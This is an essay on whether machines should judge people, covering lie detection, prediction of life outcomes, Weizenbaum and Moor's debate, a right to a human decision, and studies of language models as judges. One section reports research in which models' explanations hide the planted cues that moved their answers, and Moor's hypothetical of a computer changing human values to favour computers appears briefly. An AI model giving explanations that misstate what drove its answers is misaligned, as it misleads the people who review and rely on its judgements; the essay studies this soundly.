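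Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which judges had aids such as polygraph records. Their 54% figure is for people watching or listening to a stranger, usually for about a minute. Comparing a statement with documents is a different task, and software has an obvious advantage there because it can search thousands of messages. If the accused student says she wrote her essay in March but the file dates from May, the contradiction can be found without studying her face, though it wouldn't show whether she lied or misremembered.

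### What people will do next

A model that correctly infers a person's state of mind may still fail to predict how a conversation will continue. *DialToM* (2026) found that language models were good at inferring speakers' beliefs, desires and intentions from a conversation. But when the models were given only a description of a speaker's state of mind and asked which continuation of the conversation fitted it, most failed, and several scored near or below chance.

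The best-known test of how well data can predict people's lives is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. The organisers gave 160 teams thousands of facts about each of several thousand American families, gathered between a child's birth and the age of nine. The teams predicted six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The organisers scored the predictions by *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than giving every family the average. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and only about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. These entries were only slightly better than a simple model with four variables.

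The teams used many different methods but tended to make errors on the same families. Some of the organisers later interviewed 40 of the families to find out why, and concluded in 2024 that many life outcomes will remain hard to predict even with complex algorithms and large datasets. Some of what shapes a teenager's grades, such as a death or a neighbour's help, happens after data collection ends or is never recorded. Today's methods might get more out of the same records than the teams did in 2017, but they couldn't recover information the records don't contain.

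The challenge didn't ask social workers to make the same predictions, so it can't show whether people would have done better. The earlier research gives little reason to think so. Forecasts of violence by psychiatric patients, for example, became somewhat more accurate between 1970 and 2000, and formulas outperformed clinicians. A weak formula may therefore be the best forecasting method available to an institution that has to rank people by risk. But a formula with an *R*² of 0.05 leaves nearly all of the variation between families unexplained, so it is far too weak to justify telling a particular family that it is heading for eviction.

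### Where there is nothing to check against

Machines most clearly outperform people at combining recorded facts to predict an outcome that someone will later record, and at naming the emotion most observers would see. Neither people nor machines can reliably tell from a stranger's manner whether she is lying, or from her voice how excited she feels. Researchers could establish this only because they had an answer that didn't come from the person or machine being tested. They had told the speakers to lie, asked them how they felt, or waited to see what happened.

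Many of the judgements that institutions most want to make can't be checked against a known answer. A parole board can find out in five years whether a prisoner has been arrested again, but this won't show whether he was truly sorry, because some people reoffend despite remorse and others stay out of trouble without it. Comparing a system's verdicts with the board's would not help, since either could be wrong. Disputes about an unsettled standard, such as how much AI help makes an essay dishonest, also have no answer to check against.

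A confession or a discovered message sometimes reveals the truth later. Those cases can be used to check a system's judgments, but they are probably not typical, because careful cheats leave fewer messages and innocent people have nothing to confess. A university could instead ask volunteers to cheat and test whether a system identifies them, but they would have the university's permission, so they would not be deceiving it.

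## The argument that machines should never decide such matters

Nobody can show that a machine judges remorse better than a parole board, because there is no independent answer to compare them with. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that we shouldn't hand such judgements even to a machine that got them right. He used judges and psychiatrists as his examples.

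Weizenbaum had written ELIZA, a program that played a therapist in a first interview with a patient. Angus (1979), in *Wisdom and Machines*, explains that Weizenbaum chose a style of therapy in which the therapist gives little direction, because the program would then not need a store of knowledge about the world. Many people still took ELIZA as proof that computers could understand ordinary language. Weizenbaum thought that no general solution to that problem was possible, since the meaning of everyday talk depends so much on its context.

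### Weizenbaum's premises

The argument starts from a distinction between deciding and choosing. Just Tech's summary of *Computer Power and Human Reason* describes deciding as a computation that somebody could eventually program. Choosing comes from judgement, which takes in emotions and other things that aren't mathematical. On this view, a program could look up the prison term for a third burglary, but a judge who asks whether this burglar deserves another chance is choosing.

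Weizenbaum also held that judging people draws on a life the judge shares with them, which a machine doesn't have. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, his answer to a hostile review by a leading AI researcher, Weizenbaum (1976) repeated that he saw no limit to the intelligence a computer might reach. But he argued that people learn much of what they know by growing up among other people, and that a computer's experience of the world must be different. He concluded that its intelligence would always be alien to a certain range of human affairs.

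The last premise concerns the grounds of a decision. Weizenbaum grants that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and may sometimes be correct, but says they do so "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept" (quoted in James Moor, *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, 1979). Weizenbaum thought it obscene even to ask what a judge or a psychiatrist knows that we cannot tell a computer.

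In his answer to McCarthy, Weizenbaum raises a separate objection to machine psychotherapy, based on what it does to the patient. He pointed out that lobotomy also "cures" some mental disorders, but harms the patient. He feared that patients treated by a computer would come to see themselves as mere objects, much as some surgeons come to see everyone that way after years of cutting and sewing. Researchers could test this prediction. The legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, cites a report that users of Woebot, an automated therapist, found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged. This is weak evidence against Weizenbaum's prediction, since people can feel at ease with a program and still come to think less of themselves.

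### Deciding, choosing and the power to decide

Moor's reply begins with the doubt that computers decide anything. In a narrow sense, deciding is only selecting a course of action, as when someone picks a card for a magician. In a broad sense, it includes finding the options and weighing them. A sceptic might say that a computer decides only in the narrow sense, as a tossed coin does, but Moor offers a draughts program by A. L. Samuel as a counterexample. The program looked a few moves ahead and scored each resulting position with a formula. It adjusted the formula with experience, sometimes by playing against itself, and eventually beat a champion. Moor adds that deciding does not have to be conscious, since drivers make complex decisions in heavy traffic while thinking about something else.

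This doesn't quite answer Weizenbaum's distinction, because a draughts program is given the single goal of winning, while a judge considering leniency has to weigh one goal against another. Making a calculation more accurate doesn't turn it into a choice. The distinction doesn't disqualify a judge from another culture, because she chooses as much as a local judge does.

The distinction gives no reason to prefer choosing. The clinicians in Meehl's studies were free to use their impressions and feelings, and formulas still matched or beat them nearly every time. If choosing has an advantage, it must lie outside forecasting, for example in deciding what to do about a forecast or whether someone deserves blame.

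Some people object that computers never decide, because people merely use them to make decisions. Moor replies that this confuses the *ability* to decide with the *power* to decide. Many Americans may be able to make presidential decisions, but only one has the power, which comes from an election under the Constitution. People can delegate power to a computer in the same way, or withhold it even from a competent one. A university might reserve findings of misconduct for a panel of staff and students simply because it wants its own members to make them.

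### How to test a judge's competence

Moor regards a computer's ability at any intellectual task as an empirical question. In 1979, he thought nobody knew whether computers would ever match people at most kinds of decision. He distrusted the 1958 prediction by the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell that machines would soon handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He equally distrusted the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's view that further significant progress was extremely unlikely. Mathematical logic doesn't settle the question. No computer can work out, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop running, but people can't either.

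The right evidence depends on how clear the standards are. Under *clear standards*, every decision, or series of decisions, is plainly correct or incorrect. If someone regularly picks winning horses, it hardly matters that she can't explain how. Under *fuzzy standards*, at least some decisions are hard to classify. Nobody can count how many of a professor's grades were correct, but a colleague can ask for the reasons behind each one. The fuzzier the standards, the more Moor relies on these justifications and the less on the track record.

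Moor thought that computers could already pass a test of this kind. MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on drugs for bacterial infections, applied more than 200 rules and could show a doctor which ones had led to its advice. Specialists sometimes disagreed about the right treatment, but in an early evaluation they found 75% of the program's recommendations acceptable. The judges and psychiatrists in Weizenbaum's examples also work under fuzzy standards. Moor could imagine a computer that supported its rulings with detailed precedents and a superb theory of justice, so that experts thought it as competent as themselves. He admitted that this might never happen, and claimed only that Weizenbaum had not shown it to be impossible.

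Moor's two tests don't deal well with remorse. A professor's grade is correct only to the extent that good reasons support it, so testing the reasons tests the grade. But whether a prisoner is sorry is a matter of fact, and a parole board can have excellent reasons to believe he is when he is faking. Moor allows justifications to count even under clear standards when no track record is available, but they can show only that the board reasoned well from its evidence, not that it reached the truth. If a machine makes the judgment, the reasons it offers may also not be the ones that produced its answer.

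Moor's approach also gives reason not to trust computers too readily. He argues that "the computer says so" should carry no weight until someone has rigorously tested the computer at that task. He imagines a company announcing that a computer has decided to lay off 20% of the staff, when the computer has only listed the 20% who joined most recently.

### The informed outsider

Weizenbaum compared computers to outsiders in another culture, and argued that an outsider's grounds for deciding must be inappropriate to the situation. That argument would also disqualify many human judges, such as a magistrate from the capital who hears a case in a remote village, or an asylum judge who has never seen the applicant's country.

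Moor thinks Weizenbaum mistook a lack of information for a lack of competence. A visiting doctor may make better medical decisions than anyone in the community she visits, and a computer that never has an infection may still be very good at treating one. An *informed outsider* can be competent, though we may have other reasons for denying an outsider the power to decide.

Moor's examples are easy because bacteria respond to a drug the same way whatever the patient's customs. Telling a respectful manner from an insolent one is harder, and a newcomer to a culture may need years to learn it. A shared background did help people slightly in guessing what the writers of social media posts had felt, but language models, which shared no background with the writers, did better. If "alien" means less accurate, the premise is false for at least that task. Weizenbaum was writing when programmers mostly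 had to supply a computer's knowledge by hand. Today's models learn from an enormous written record of human life.

Weizenbaum could answer that the foreign judge isn't an outsider, since she too was once a child, has felt pain and will die. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* argues similarly that we know torture is wrong partly because we have felt pain, so a computer that feels nothing could know moral facts only superficially. This argument doesn't exclude the foreign judge, and it doesn't predict that the computer's decisions will be morally worse. But some people are born unable to feel physical pain, and it would be strange to bar them from judging a torture case. They learn what pain means to others from what others tell them, as a language model does. They do have other feelings to compare it with, so the cases aren't quite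 alike.

The remaining claim is that even a machine's correct decisions have unacceptable bases. Moor points out that "bases" could mean either the machine's internal workings or the justifications it can give. Whether its workings resemble ours depends on how we describe them. The draughts program looks ahead as people do, but no person scores positions with a polynomial. Moor adds that if a computer became better than people at some kind of decision, it would very probably have a different basis for it.

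Afrouzi, in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, defends a modern version of Weizenbaum's claim. Afrouzi argues that even if an AI system could accurately predict how a good judge would decide a case, its prediction would come from correlations between features such as patterns of syntax in legal texts, not from the kind of rationale that a valid judgment requires. This is convincing for a system that only predicts verdicts, because a defendant is entitled to hear what he did and which law it broke, and a forecast that a good judge would probably convict doesn't tell him either.

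The objection to such a system holds even if the system is accurate, but it also applies to a human judge who convicts because of the defendant's face, however often she is right. It doesn't apply to a foreign judge who applies the law to the evidence, and it wouldn't apply to a machine that did the same. To exclude every possible machine, Afrouzi has to show that none could do this.

### Three maxims and one prohibition

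Even a competent machine might be the wrong one to decide. Moor considers three general rules that would bar computers from making some decisions, and rejects each with a counterexample.

| Proposed rule: computers should never make decisions that... | Why it is plausible | Moor's counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| humans want to make | People enjoy running their own lives, and a computer that chose which shoe to put on first would be a pointless intrusion | A computer whose diagnoses and treatments saved many more lives than doctors' decisions |
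| humans can make more competently | Nobody wants the worse judge in matters of life and death | Factory work or long space flights so boring or dangerous that sparing people is worth some loss of competence |
| humans cannot override | Science fiction is full of computers that enslave people | Self-driving cars that greatly reduce deaths, when accidents soar each time a person takes over |

Moor concludes that we should ask in each situation whether using a computer promotes our goals and values better than using a person.

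His counterexamples mostly rely on outcomes that people can count, such as deaths and accidents. Nobody can count wrongful findings of dishonesty that way, because most never come to light. In the factory example, the workers whom the computer spares are also the ones who would have suffered, whereas a university that used a less competent machine to spare its tutors some tedious reading would make its students bear the errors.

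Moor's one prohibition is that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values, and the priorities among them, should be. Basic values include human life and happiness, less suffering, and the search for truth. We judge every other decision by these values and have no further standard for judging the values themselves, so a computer that changed them could no longer be working for our ends. It might, for example, promote the welfare of computers at the expense of people. Moor thought the prohibition would restrict computers very little, since people rarely change their basic values. He also held that people remain responsible for asking whether a computer is competent and why they should use it.

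Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, objects that the prohibition is impossible to keep because of the nature of values and how they are intertwined in computer decision making. Even setting the essay detector's threshold means weighing catching cheats against protecting honest students, though a committee can at least make that choice openly.

A language model used to judge whether a student's use of AI was dishonest is harder to control. It must weigh her honesty, the unclear rules and her classmates' interests, perhaps without instructions on how much each should count. Moor could reply that applying our priorities is different from deciding what they should be. That reply works where people have settled their priorities, but if teachers disagree about how much help is acceptable, a machine that rules on hundreds of cases is in effect setting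 the priority itself. Prohibiting machines from setting priorities would then exclude them from many more decisions than Moor expected.

### Whether a model can infer what people value

A model might respect our priorities if it could work them out from what people have written, but Queloz, in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, gives a reason to doubt that it can. He starts from a remark by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that true things are all connected in a relatively simple web that lies don't fit into. If so, a model can fill gaps and correct errors in its training data by checking what fits with the rest.

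Queloz calls a body of truths *systematic* if they are consistent and support one another, so that anyone who knows enough of them can infer the rest. The facts of geography are systematic in this sense, and so are the facts about a crime. Several witnesses may agree on a false story, but the story will probably contradict something the detective has established beyond doubt.

Truths about values may not be systematic. Value pluralists such as the philosophers Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams hold that there are several distinct values, which often conflict and can't all be measured on a common scale. If two beliefs about geography conflict, at least one is false. But it may be true both that honesty requires someone to tell a friend bad news and that kindness requires her to keep quiet. She has to judge which matters more this time, and she still regrets overriding the other. A model therefore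 can't treat such a conflict as a sign of error, or infer a missing value from those it already has, so it depends on what its training data happen to cover.

Developers can at least train a model to detect such conflicts. Kaleido, one of Queloz's examples, learned from a collection of 218,000 values, rights and duties attached to 31,000 situations. For a lie that protects a friend's feelings, it can list honesty and the friend's well-being, and score how relevant each is. Queloz thinks such a list could usefully remind people of things they had overlooked. But another model, GPT-4, generated the collection, so the score mostly reflects how likely GPT-4 was to generate a value for that situation, and doesn't show how much the value should count.

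Queloz adds that nobody can hand over the final step of deciding what to do. Someone torn between philosophy and consulting may have a complete list of considerations and still have to find out which matter most to her. Even if she resolves to do whatever the AI recommends, she still has to decide when and how to do it. This part of the argument is about running one's own life, so it has less force when a tutor is judging a student.

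The point about systematic truths applies more directly to interpretive judgements, but only to some of them. Whether the accused student knew the rule is a matter of fact, and the answer has to fit her messages, her drafts and the dates on her files. Queloz's argument gives no reason to think a model would be bad at working this out. The argument applies when the university has to decide whether she acted dishonestly and its staff rank the relevant values differently. A more accurate machine may not help there, because there may be no single right answer to find.

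A judge from another culture couldn't deduce how a community ranks loyalty and honesty either. She would have to learn it case by case, and a model may have read far more cases than she has. The argument also depends on value pluralism, which utilitarians reject because they measure every value by its contribution to well-being.

### A right to a human decision

Many governments have endorsed a legal version of Weizenbaum's conclusion. *The right to human decision* distinguishes three forms: a right to contest an AI's decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out in favour of a human decision-maker, and a complete ban on machines making certain decisions. Only the ban matches Weizenbaum's "never". The best-known provision is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant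 effects. As Huq notes, people design and train all these systems, so the right is meaningful only if it requires a person to step in after the machine has classified someone.

Huq looks for a justification for a right to a human decision and finds none that works in general. Accuracy doesn't justify it, because machines often make fewer errors than people at tasks both can perform. Dignity may favour either side, since a rushed hearing before a powerful stranger who dislikes you can be more humiliating than an impersonal calculation. The need for reasons doesn't rule out machines in particular, because officials often give none, while a system's designers build reasons into it when they choose its aims and data. Huq also considers wider social dangers, such as excessive trust in automation and the growing power of governments and large companies, but thinks audits and direct limits on power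 would address them better than a right that individuals have to invoke one at a time.

The hardest case for Huq is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost her chance of federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious official looked into it. Huq replies that a right has to be judged by all the cases it affects. Reviewers will miss some errors and introduce others, and people with weak claims will appeal too. Probation officers who overrode risk scores made the predictions less accurate overall. After the Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom to depart from sentencing guidelines in 2005, differences between judges almost doubled in some places. Huq would rather correct the system for everyone, and suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision".

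This evidence is mostly about forecasts, and although the sentencing example shows that judges disagreed with one another more, it doesn't show that they sentenced less justly. Huq excludes decisions with an ethical component because he thought machines could not make them effectively in the foreseeable future. In practice, he therefore agrees with Weizenbaum about many interpretive judgements, but his reason would no longer apply if machines overcame that technical limit. Cox (2026) calls the general idea behind positions like Huq's the Better Decision Argument, which holds that people are owed the better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. Cox also notes that human judges sometimes don't know what they ought to do.

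*Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) argues that where someone's life or liberty is at stake, a machine's decision can be an injustice even if human experts agree that it is right, because respect for the person requires a moral agent who takes responsibility for the decision and shares the person's vulnerability. Greater accuracy doesn't answer this argument. A judge from another culture meets the requirement, because she too can suffer and lose her freedom. A judge who approves a machine's verdicts in a few seconds each arguably doesn't meet it.

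The argument applies more clearly to prison sentences than to a university's misconduct letter. But if a machine convicted fewer innocent people, keeping the decision with human judges would send some innocent people to prison whom the machine would have cleared. Anyone who accepts the argument has to say how many such convictions they would accept to keep the decision human.

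## Language models that give reasons for their judgements

An essay detector returns a score of 0.93 and nothing else. A language model given the same essay, the course rules and the student's messages could return two pages of reasons for concluding that she had acted dishonestly. These pages look like the justification Moor asked for where standards are fuzzy.

People want reasons for different purposes, though. A senior colleague uses them to judge whether the decision-maker is competent. An investigator wants a true account of what caused the decision. The student wants something she can dispute, such as a claim about one of her messages that she can show to be wrong. Reasons can serve one purpose and fail another. If a judge rules against a man because she dislikes him and then writes a careful opinion about his contract, the opinion gives him plenty to dispute on appeal but misstates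 why she ruled against him.

### Reasons that experts read blind

Models can already pass Moor's test by writing short legal explanations that experts prefer to those of other experts. Salinas and colleagues (2026) compared models with law professors as tutors in contract law, where many questions have no single right answer. According to Leodex's *Stanford Study*, the professors who judged the answers didn't know who had written them, and preferred the models' about 75% of the time. They flagged 3.53% of the models' answers as harmful, against 12.06% of the professors'.

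Full rulings are harder for models to write. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), models took the qualifying exam for the Polish board that hears appeals over public contracts. The examiners found "cardinal errors" in their work, and one remarked that it "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a newer model, GPT-5.4, reasoned about freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights, which decides them in four steps. The model went through nearly all the steps even when the instructions didn't describe them, and its reasoning scored between average and good for completeness. But more complete reasoning did not come with more accurate verdicts. The instructions that produced the best reasoning led to predictions no better than always guessing the more common outcome.

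A model can even give good reasons for both answers to the same question. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, put 500 legal disputes to three models, asking each question repeatedly in identical words. Each model sometimes named different winners on different tries, and on 24 questions all three did. A legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model had ruled for opposite sides, and found no unsound analysis. Close cases do have good arguments on both sides, which is why appeal courts split. But if a model could have given equally good reasons for the opposite ruling, its reasons give an examiner little ground for trusting its choice.

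Among people, a well-reasoned opinion is some evidence of competence, because it is hard to write one without understanding the case. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* that language models break this link, since they produce persuasive legal prose without the work that usually lies behind it. They raise the prospect that fluent legal text no longer guarantees anything of substance. Even if fluency guarantees nothing, a reviewer who checks each claim against the file can still find out whether the model has the facts and the law right. She can't easily find out whether it weighed them well, and in an interpretive judgement the weighing is often the disputed part.

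### Rules, sympathy and precedent

Researchers can also test a model by changing one feature of a case at a time and comparing its verdicts. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The four versions of the case varied how sympathetic the defendant appeared and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent, meaning earlier rulings on the same point. The judges' decisions were affected by how sympathetic the defendant appeared, but not by precedent. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern, as law students had in the earlier experiment. Posner and Saran tried several ways of instructing the model to decide more like the judges, but none worked.

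In a later experiment, human judges and language models decided which American state's law should govern a claim from a car accident. Some versions of the case called for a fixed rule, and others for a looser standard that allows discretion. In an April 2026 lecture, summarised in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner reported that the human judges reached inconsistent results and made occasional mistakes, while the models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, made none. A "mistake" here means a departure from the law, but under a loose standard some departures may be a legitimate use of discretion.

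*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) examines the tension between following a rule and doing justice in a particular case. It compares three models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in about 50,000 decisions. People balanced law and justice. Models told to follow the law largely ignored justice, and models told to do justice ignored the law. Asking a model to consider sympathy for a litigant, or to predict what a judge would decide, made it only somewhat less rigid. Whoever writes the instruction to such a model therefore makes much of the choice between law and justice that a human judge would make case by case.

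Posner doubts that the stricter judge is the better one. He points out that law students are formalists too, and asks whether anyone would want them as judges. But people may distrust students for their inexperience rather than their formalism. In the war crimes case, sympathy was legally irrelevant, so a defendant with an unpleasant character has good reason to prefer GPT-4o, the stricter judge. The argument for discretion is stronger when whoever wrote the rule didn't foresee the case. For example, a university that bans machine-written drafts may not have thought of a student whose other teacher required them. A judge who automatically applies the ban to her is consistent but hasn't considered its purpose.

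In five experiments, *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) found that at least some language models respond to both the text and the purpose of a rule much as people do. Current models differ widely in how they go wrong. *JusticeAxis* (2026) checks whether a model's judgement is closest to a sound one, a rigid application of the rule, or discretion with no legal basis. Gemini 3.8 Flash was closest to the sound judgement in 91% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 84%. Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model whose weights anyone can download, was closest in 34%, and erred more often through groundless discretion (45%) than through rigidity (20%). Adding a legal search tool to another downloadable model, Qwen3.8-27B, cut its groundless judgements from 30% to under 2%, while its rigid ones rose from 15% to 18%.

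A model's consistency may also depend on how familiar the rule is. *Using Differences in State Law to Test Whether LLMs Reason or Remember* tests models on legal points where American states have different rules. Models did best with the rule that most states share, worst with the minority rule, and in between with rules the researchers had made up. This suggests that the majority rule interferes with the minority one. A department whose policy on AI differs from that of most universities should expect similar interference from the more common policy.

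Nobody knows the correct sentence for a crime, so *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) used the average of the judges' sentences as its benchmark. Every model came closer to that average than the judges did, and the researchers suggest that models can therefore sentence more accurately. A defendant who would otherwise have faced an unusually severe judge benefits from a sentence closer to the average. But any system that has learned to recognize typical sentences will stay near the average, so if judges as a group treat some kind of offender too harshly, the system will too.

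### What ordinary people would take a text to mean

American courts often ask how an ordinary speaker of English would understand a contract or a statute. In 2024 a federal appeals court considered whether a contractor's insurance covered his installation of a ground-level trampoline in a family's garden. One of the judges, Kevin Newsom, asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". Newsom thought models could help because they learn from a wide range of writing, from novels to comment threads.

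Grimmelmann and colleagues see two gaps between this idea and a usable method. One is reliability, because small changes to the question or the software can reverse the answer. The other is whether the method measures ordinary meaning at all, since a method can give the same answer every time and still measure the wrong thing.

Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, measured both gaps with 138 invented insurance disputes. They put each dispute to 15 models in nine wordings that should all lead to the same result, such as "yes or no?", "no or yes?" and a request to agree or disagree with a statement. Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same answer under every wording. The share of claims that one 70-billion-parameter Llama model judged to be covered differed by 46 percentage points depending on whether it was asked to agree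 that the claim was covered or that it was not.

These figures understate how well models can do. Some of the wordings contain double negatives that would confuse people too, and the people in the comparison had answered only a plain question. GPT-4, the best model tested, gave the same answer to at least eight of the nine wordings in about half of the disputes. Most of the other models were small, and several had little training beyond predicting text. Purushothama and colleagues describe a 2026 follow-up in which GPT-5 gave relatively consistent answers across wordings when it reasoned before answering.

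The second gap has been harder to close. With the best wording, and a cut-off the researchers set using the human answers, GPT-4 matched the majority of people in 83% of disputes. Always answering "covered" would have matched the majority in 61%. In one dispute, a sculptor fills a bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water from an internal source. Only 17% of people thought she was covered, but GPT-4 strongly favoured cover. The question drew attention to the words "internal source", which fit a bathtub, but paint isn't water, which may be why most people thought she wasn't covered. In the follow-up, GPT-5's answers still differed from people's.

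*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a study by the legal scholar Jonathan Choi that used questions like "is a taco a sandwich?". The answers of GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed from the average human answer by 20 to 24 percentage points, while a typical individual's answer differed from it by 21 to 23. On those questions, a judge would learn about as much from consulting one of these models as from asking one member of the public.

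The lack of variety in models' answers, already seen in the tests of emotion, matters most where the law relies on a standard such as what is "reasonable". In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 500 people and 26 models for figures such as a reasonable number of weeks to wait for a criminal trial. The models' answers mostly fell within the human range but clustered more tightly, and sometimes a model treated a variable standard as a fixed rule. The models' answers also tended to favour governments and companies, and were closer to those of white, male, older and more educated people. Because the models' answers vary less, agreement among a jury of twelve such models would mean much less than agreement among a human jury.

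Reasonable minority readings can disappear altogether when a model does the grading. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners and 26 models graded the same answers from the Thai bar exam. The examiners split between two coherent readings of a point that the grading regulations left open, and 22 of the models followed the majority's reading. An institution that chooses the model that most often agrees with the majority of its staff will build in that reading, and a student whose case depends on the other reading may never be graded under it.

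### What moved the answer

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that a model's explanation can leave out what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions after a set of worked examples in which the correct answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often, even when it was wrong, and wrote step-by-step explanations that justified that choice on other grounds. The researchers read 426 explanations for answers that followed a planted cue of this sort, and only one mentioned the cue.

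Models that reason at length before answering do somewhat better. In similar tests in 2025, Anthropic planted hints in the questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%.

*Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) applies this kind of test to legal reasoning, checking whether the authorities that a model discusses affect its verdict. On one set of cases, the researchers' alterations changed the answer 43% to 50% of the time, depending on the model, so the authorities had some effect. But while the models engaged with an authority on the surface in 70% to 100% of cases, they returned to it after committing to an answer in only 3% to 83%. The samples were small, some with only 30 cases, and the models had at most 70 billion parameters, so the figures may not hold for the leading systems.

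More reasoning does not reliably make verdicts more consistent either. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models changed their verdicts about who was at fault when researchers altered how they presented a story or asked the question. Models built for long reasoning still changed their verdicts. QwQ-32B, the one that most often wrote "but wait" and considered an alternative, reversed 27% of its verdicts after superficial changes, compared with 13% to 21% for other models. The models also tended to excuse whoever was telling the story, so the result of a misconduct case could depend on whether the file opened with the tutor's account or the student's.

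People misreport their reasons too. In an experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it had mattered when the researchers suggested it might have. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn, who ran the war crimes experiment, found that the federal judges' written reasons focused on law and policy and did not reveal the influence of the defendant's character.

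One obstacle to AI judges, according to Posner, is that nobody can be sure the reasons they state are the motives for their decisions. Many human judges would also fail that standard. Models learn from published opinions, which give what Posner calls the "official story" of judging, so they may have learned to rationalise from judges. Katz and Zamir found that having to give reasons changed people's decisions but had little effect on models' decisions. This difference favours people, because it means that writing an opinion is at least sometimes part of how they decide.

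Another difference favours models, because an investigator can test their judgements without relying on the reasons they generate. A university can run the same model again on the same file with the student's name changed, one message removed or her English corrected, and see whether the verdict changes. It would need many runs, because the verdict may vary by chance, and it would have to keep the exact version of the model. It couldn't do this with a tutor, who would remember the case. The experiment with the judges showed an effect of sympathy across a group, but couldn't show whether it had swayed any particular judge. Reruns, unlike the model's own explanation, can provide some evidence about what caused a single decision.

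### Reasons that a losing party can use

In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, which administers private alternatives to court, introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes. The parties must agree to have the case decided on documents alone, so there are no witnesses whose sincerity has to be judged. The system sets out each side's claims, lets the parties check that it has stated them correctly, and drafts an award with reasons. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it if necessary, and issues the final award. The association planned to extend the service to other kinds of dispute in 2026. In the April lecture, Posner cited the service as a sign that AI might spread in private adjudication before it does in the courts, because it should be faster and much cheaper.

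The association chose conditions that suit reasons of this kind, because people can check them against documents. If the draft includes a claim that a builder missed a deadline, the builder can point to the page of the contract that extended it, and the arbitrator can look at the same page. A claim that the builder never intended to finish on time would be harder to check. Errors in a polished draft are also hard for a human reviewer to spot, as the Polish examiners noticed. An arbitrator who reads the documents before the draft is more likely to catch an error than one who only checks that the draft makes sense.

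Some people can take part in such an exchange better than others. *Beyond Expert Benchmarks* took legal questions worded by an expert and reworded them as a calm layperson would ask them, then as a distressed one would. Of three leading models, one was almost unaffected by these changes, while the others were clearly sensitive to them. A student who writes her defence at two in the morning may therefore need help putting it into words, or a model tested on letters like hers.

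Even a good rebuttal helps only if the decision depends on the reason it rebuts. Suppose the student proves that the message quoted against her was about a different essay. A tutor who relied on that message would be embarrassed to keep the verdict and look for new grounds. A model could generate new grounds in seconds, and nothing binds it to its first answer. Posner would want a human to decide close calls, "so we can argue about it", but arguing with a human is no more useful if that person can also change grounds at will.

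The university can supply what is missing by committing to its reasons when it makes the finding and withdrawing the finding if they fail. Appeal courts treat judges in much the same way, examining the written opinion rather than the judge's private thoughts. Under this rule, a model's reasons could be useful to the student even if they misdescribed what caused its judgement. But they would not show her whether the model had reacted to her second-language English. To test that, someone would have to run the case again with the English changed.

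## Deciding on a probability and deciding that something happened

Suppose the university has done everything well. Its detector is calibrated, and its staff have read the student's messages, heard her account and agreed that there is a 93% chance she cheated. They still have to decide what to do. Asking her to talk through the essay with a tutor seems reasonable at 93%, and might be reasonable at 30%. Writing on her record that she cheated is harder to justify, because the record won't include the 7% chance that she didn't.

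### Two uses of "probably"

"She will probably miss her court date" is a claim about a probability, while "Probably, she took the money" is a claim about what she did, and the speaker adds "probably" to admit that he may be mistaken. Chiao (2023), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law*, takes this distinction from the philosopher Susan Haack and gives bail as an example. A prosecutor who opposes bail has to show that the accused is unusually likely to flee or commit a crime, not that he will do either. A patient who sues a doctor for reducing her chance of survival is also making a claim about a probability, so survival statistics are relevant to it.

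Similarly, someone who makes a *predictive decision*, such as refusing bail, acts on a risk or chance without concluding that anything has happened. Someone who makes an *attributive decision*, such as convicting a person of theft, concludes that the person did or intended something.

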